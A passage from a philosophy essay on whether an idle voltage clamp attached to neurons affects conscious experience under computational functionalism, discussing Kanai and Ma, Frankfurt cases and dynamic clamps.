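The other main reply is that an idle clamp isn't part of the computing system. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree that unused alternatives matter, but only if they belong to parts that help produce the system's present state. A recording that plays one fixed sequence does not perform the computation, because it has no alternatives. Olympia's stopped copies of Klara are not part of the system, because removing them would leave the present run unchanged. Kanai and Ma apply this rule only to Olympia, but it seems to cover the clamp too. The amplifier monitors the neurons without affecting them, so the computation and the experience would both continue.

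Gidon and colleagues compare their clamp to a device in a 1969 thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man named Jones decides to commit an immoral act, and the device would force him to do it if he changed his mind. He does it by his own choice, so the device never activates. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is still responsible. The case supports leaving idle devices out of an explanation of what someone did, but the same reasoning may not apply to experience.

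It is hard to exclude the clamp without also excluding idle parts of the brain. Under red light, neuron a receives nothing from its input node or from b, which connects only to c, d and e. Neuron a therefore plays no active part in the response to red, and a strict rule against idle parts would exclude it. But a's ability to respond is part of what distinguishes red from green in this network. Kanai and Ma need a reason to include neuron a and exclude the clamp. They could say that the neuron belongs to the network's own organisation, but the clamp is also physically connected and ready to act.

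Gidon and colleagues favour a different view, that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", meaning how the brain itself would respond to changes in, for example, temperature or acidity. But an idle voltage clamp would also stop a neuron's voltage from responding to warmth, so they can say that the natural counterfactuals survive only if they consider the neuron apart from the clamp. A functionalist can do the same for computational counterfactuals.

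*Conscious Computations* (Hardcastle, 1993) defends functionalism by distinguishing an algorithm from the actual computations that carry it out. If experience depends on the actual computation, an idle clamp might not affect experience. A functionalist who takes this view still has to explain why a rock does not perform the same computation.

### Why the kind of clamp matters

The 2025 paper cites Sharp and colleagues' dynamic-clamp article for its technique, but it simulates a voltage clamp, which sets the neuron's voltage. A dynamic clamp would let the neuron respond to new input. If a dynamic clamp replaced the synapses in the five-neuron network with accurate simulated ones, red light would still make only b fire. The replay argument is therefore not an objection to hybrid circuits.

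A dynamic clamp can also replay part of a recording. Robinson and Kawai's stored templates determined when an artificial synapse opened but left the cell's voltage free to vary. If every synapse in a network followed such a template, the neurons could no longer influence one another through those synapses, but each could still respond to an extra current.

G can have any value in the membrane equation above, so a neuron can also be partly clamped. At 20 nS the clamp would halve the model neuron's response to a small, steady current, and at 1,980 nS it would almost eliminate the response. As long as the light matches the recording, the clamp injects no current, whatever the value of G. A functionalist who thinks that unused alternatives matter therefore has to say how the experience would change as G increased, even though the neurons' activity stayed the same.
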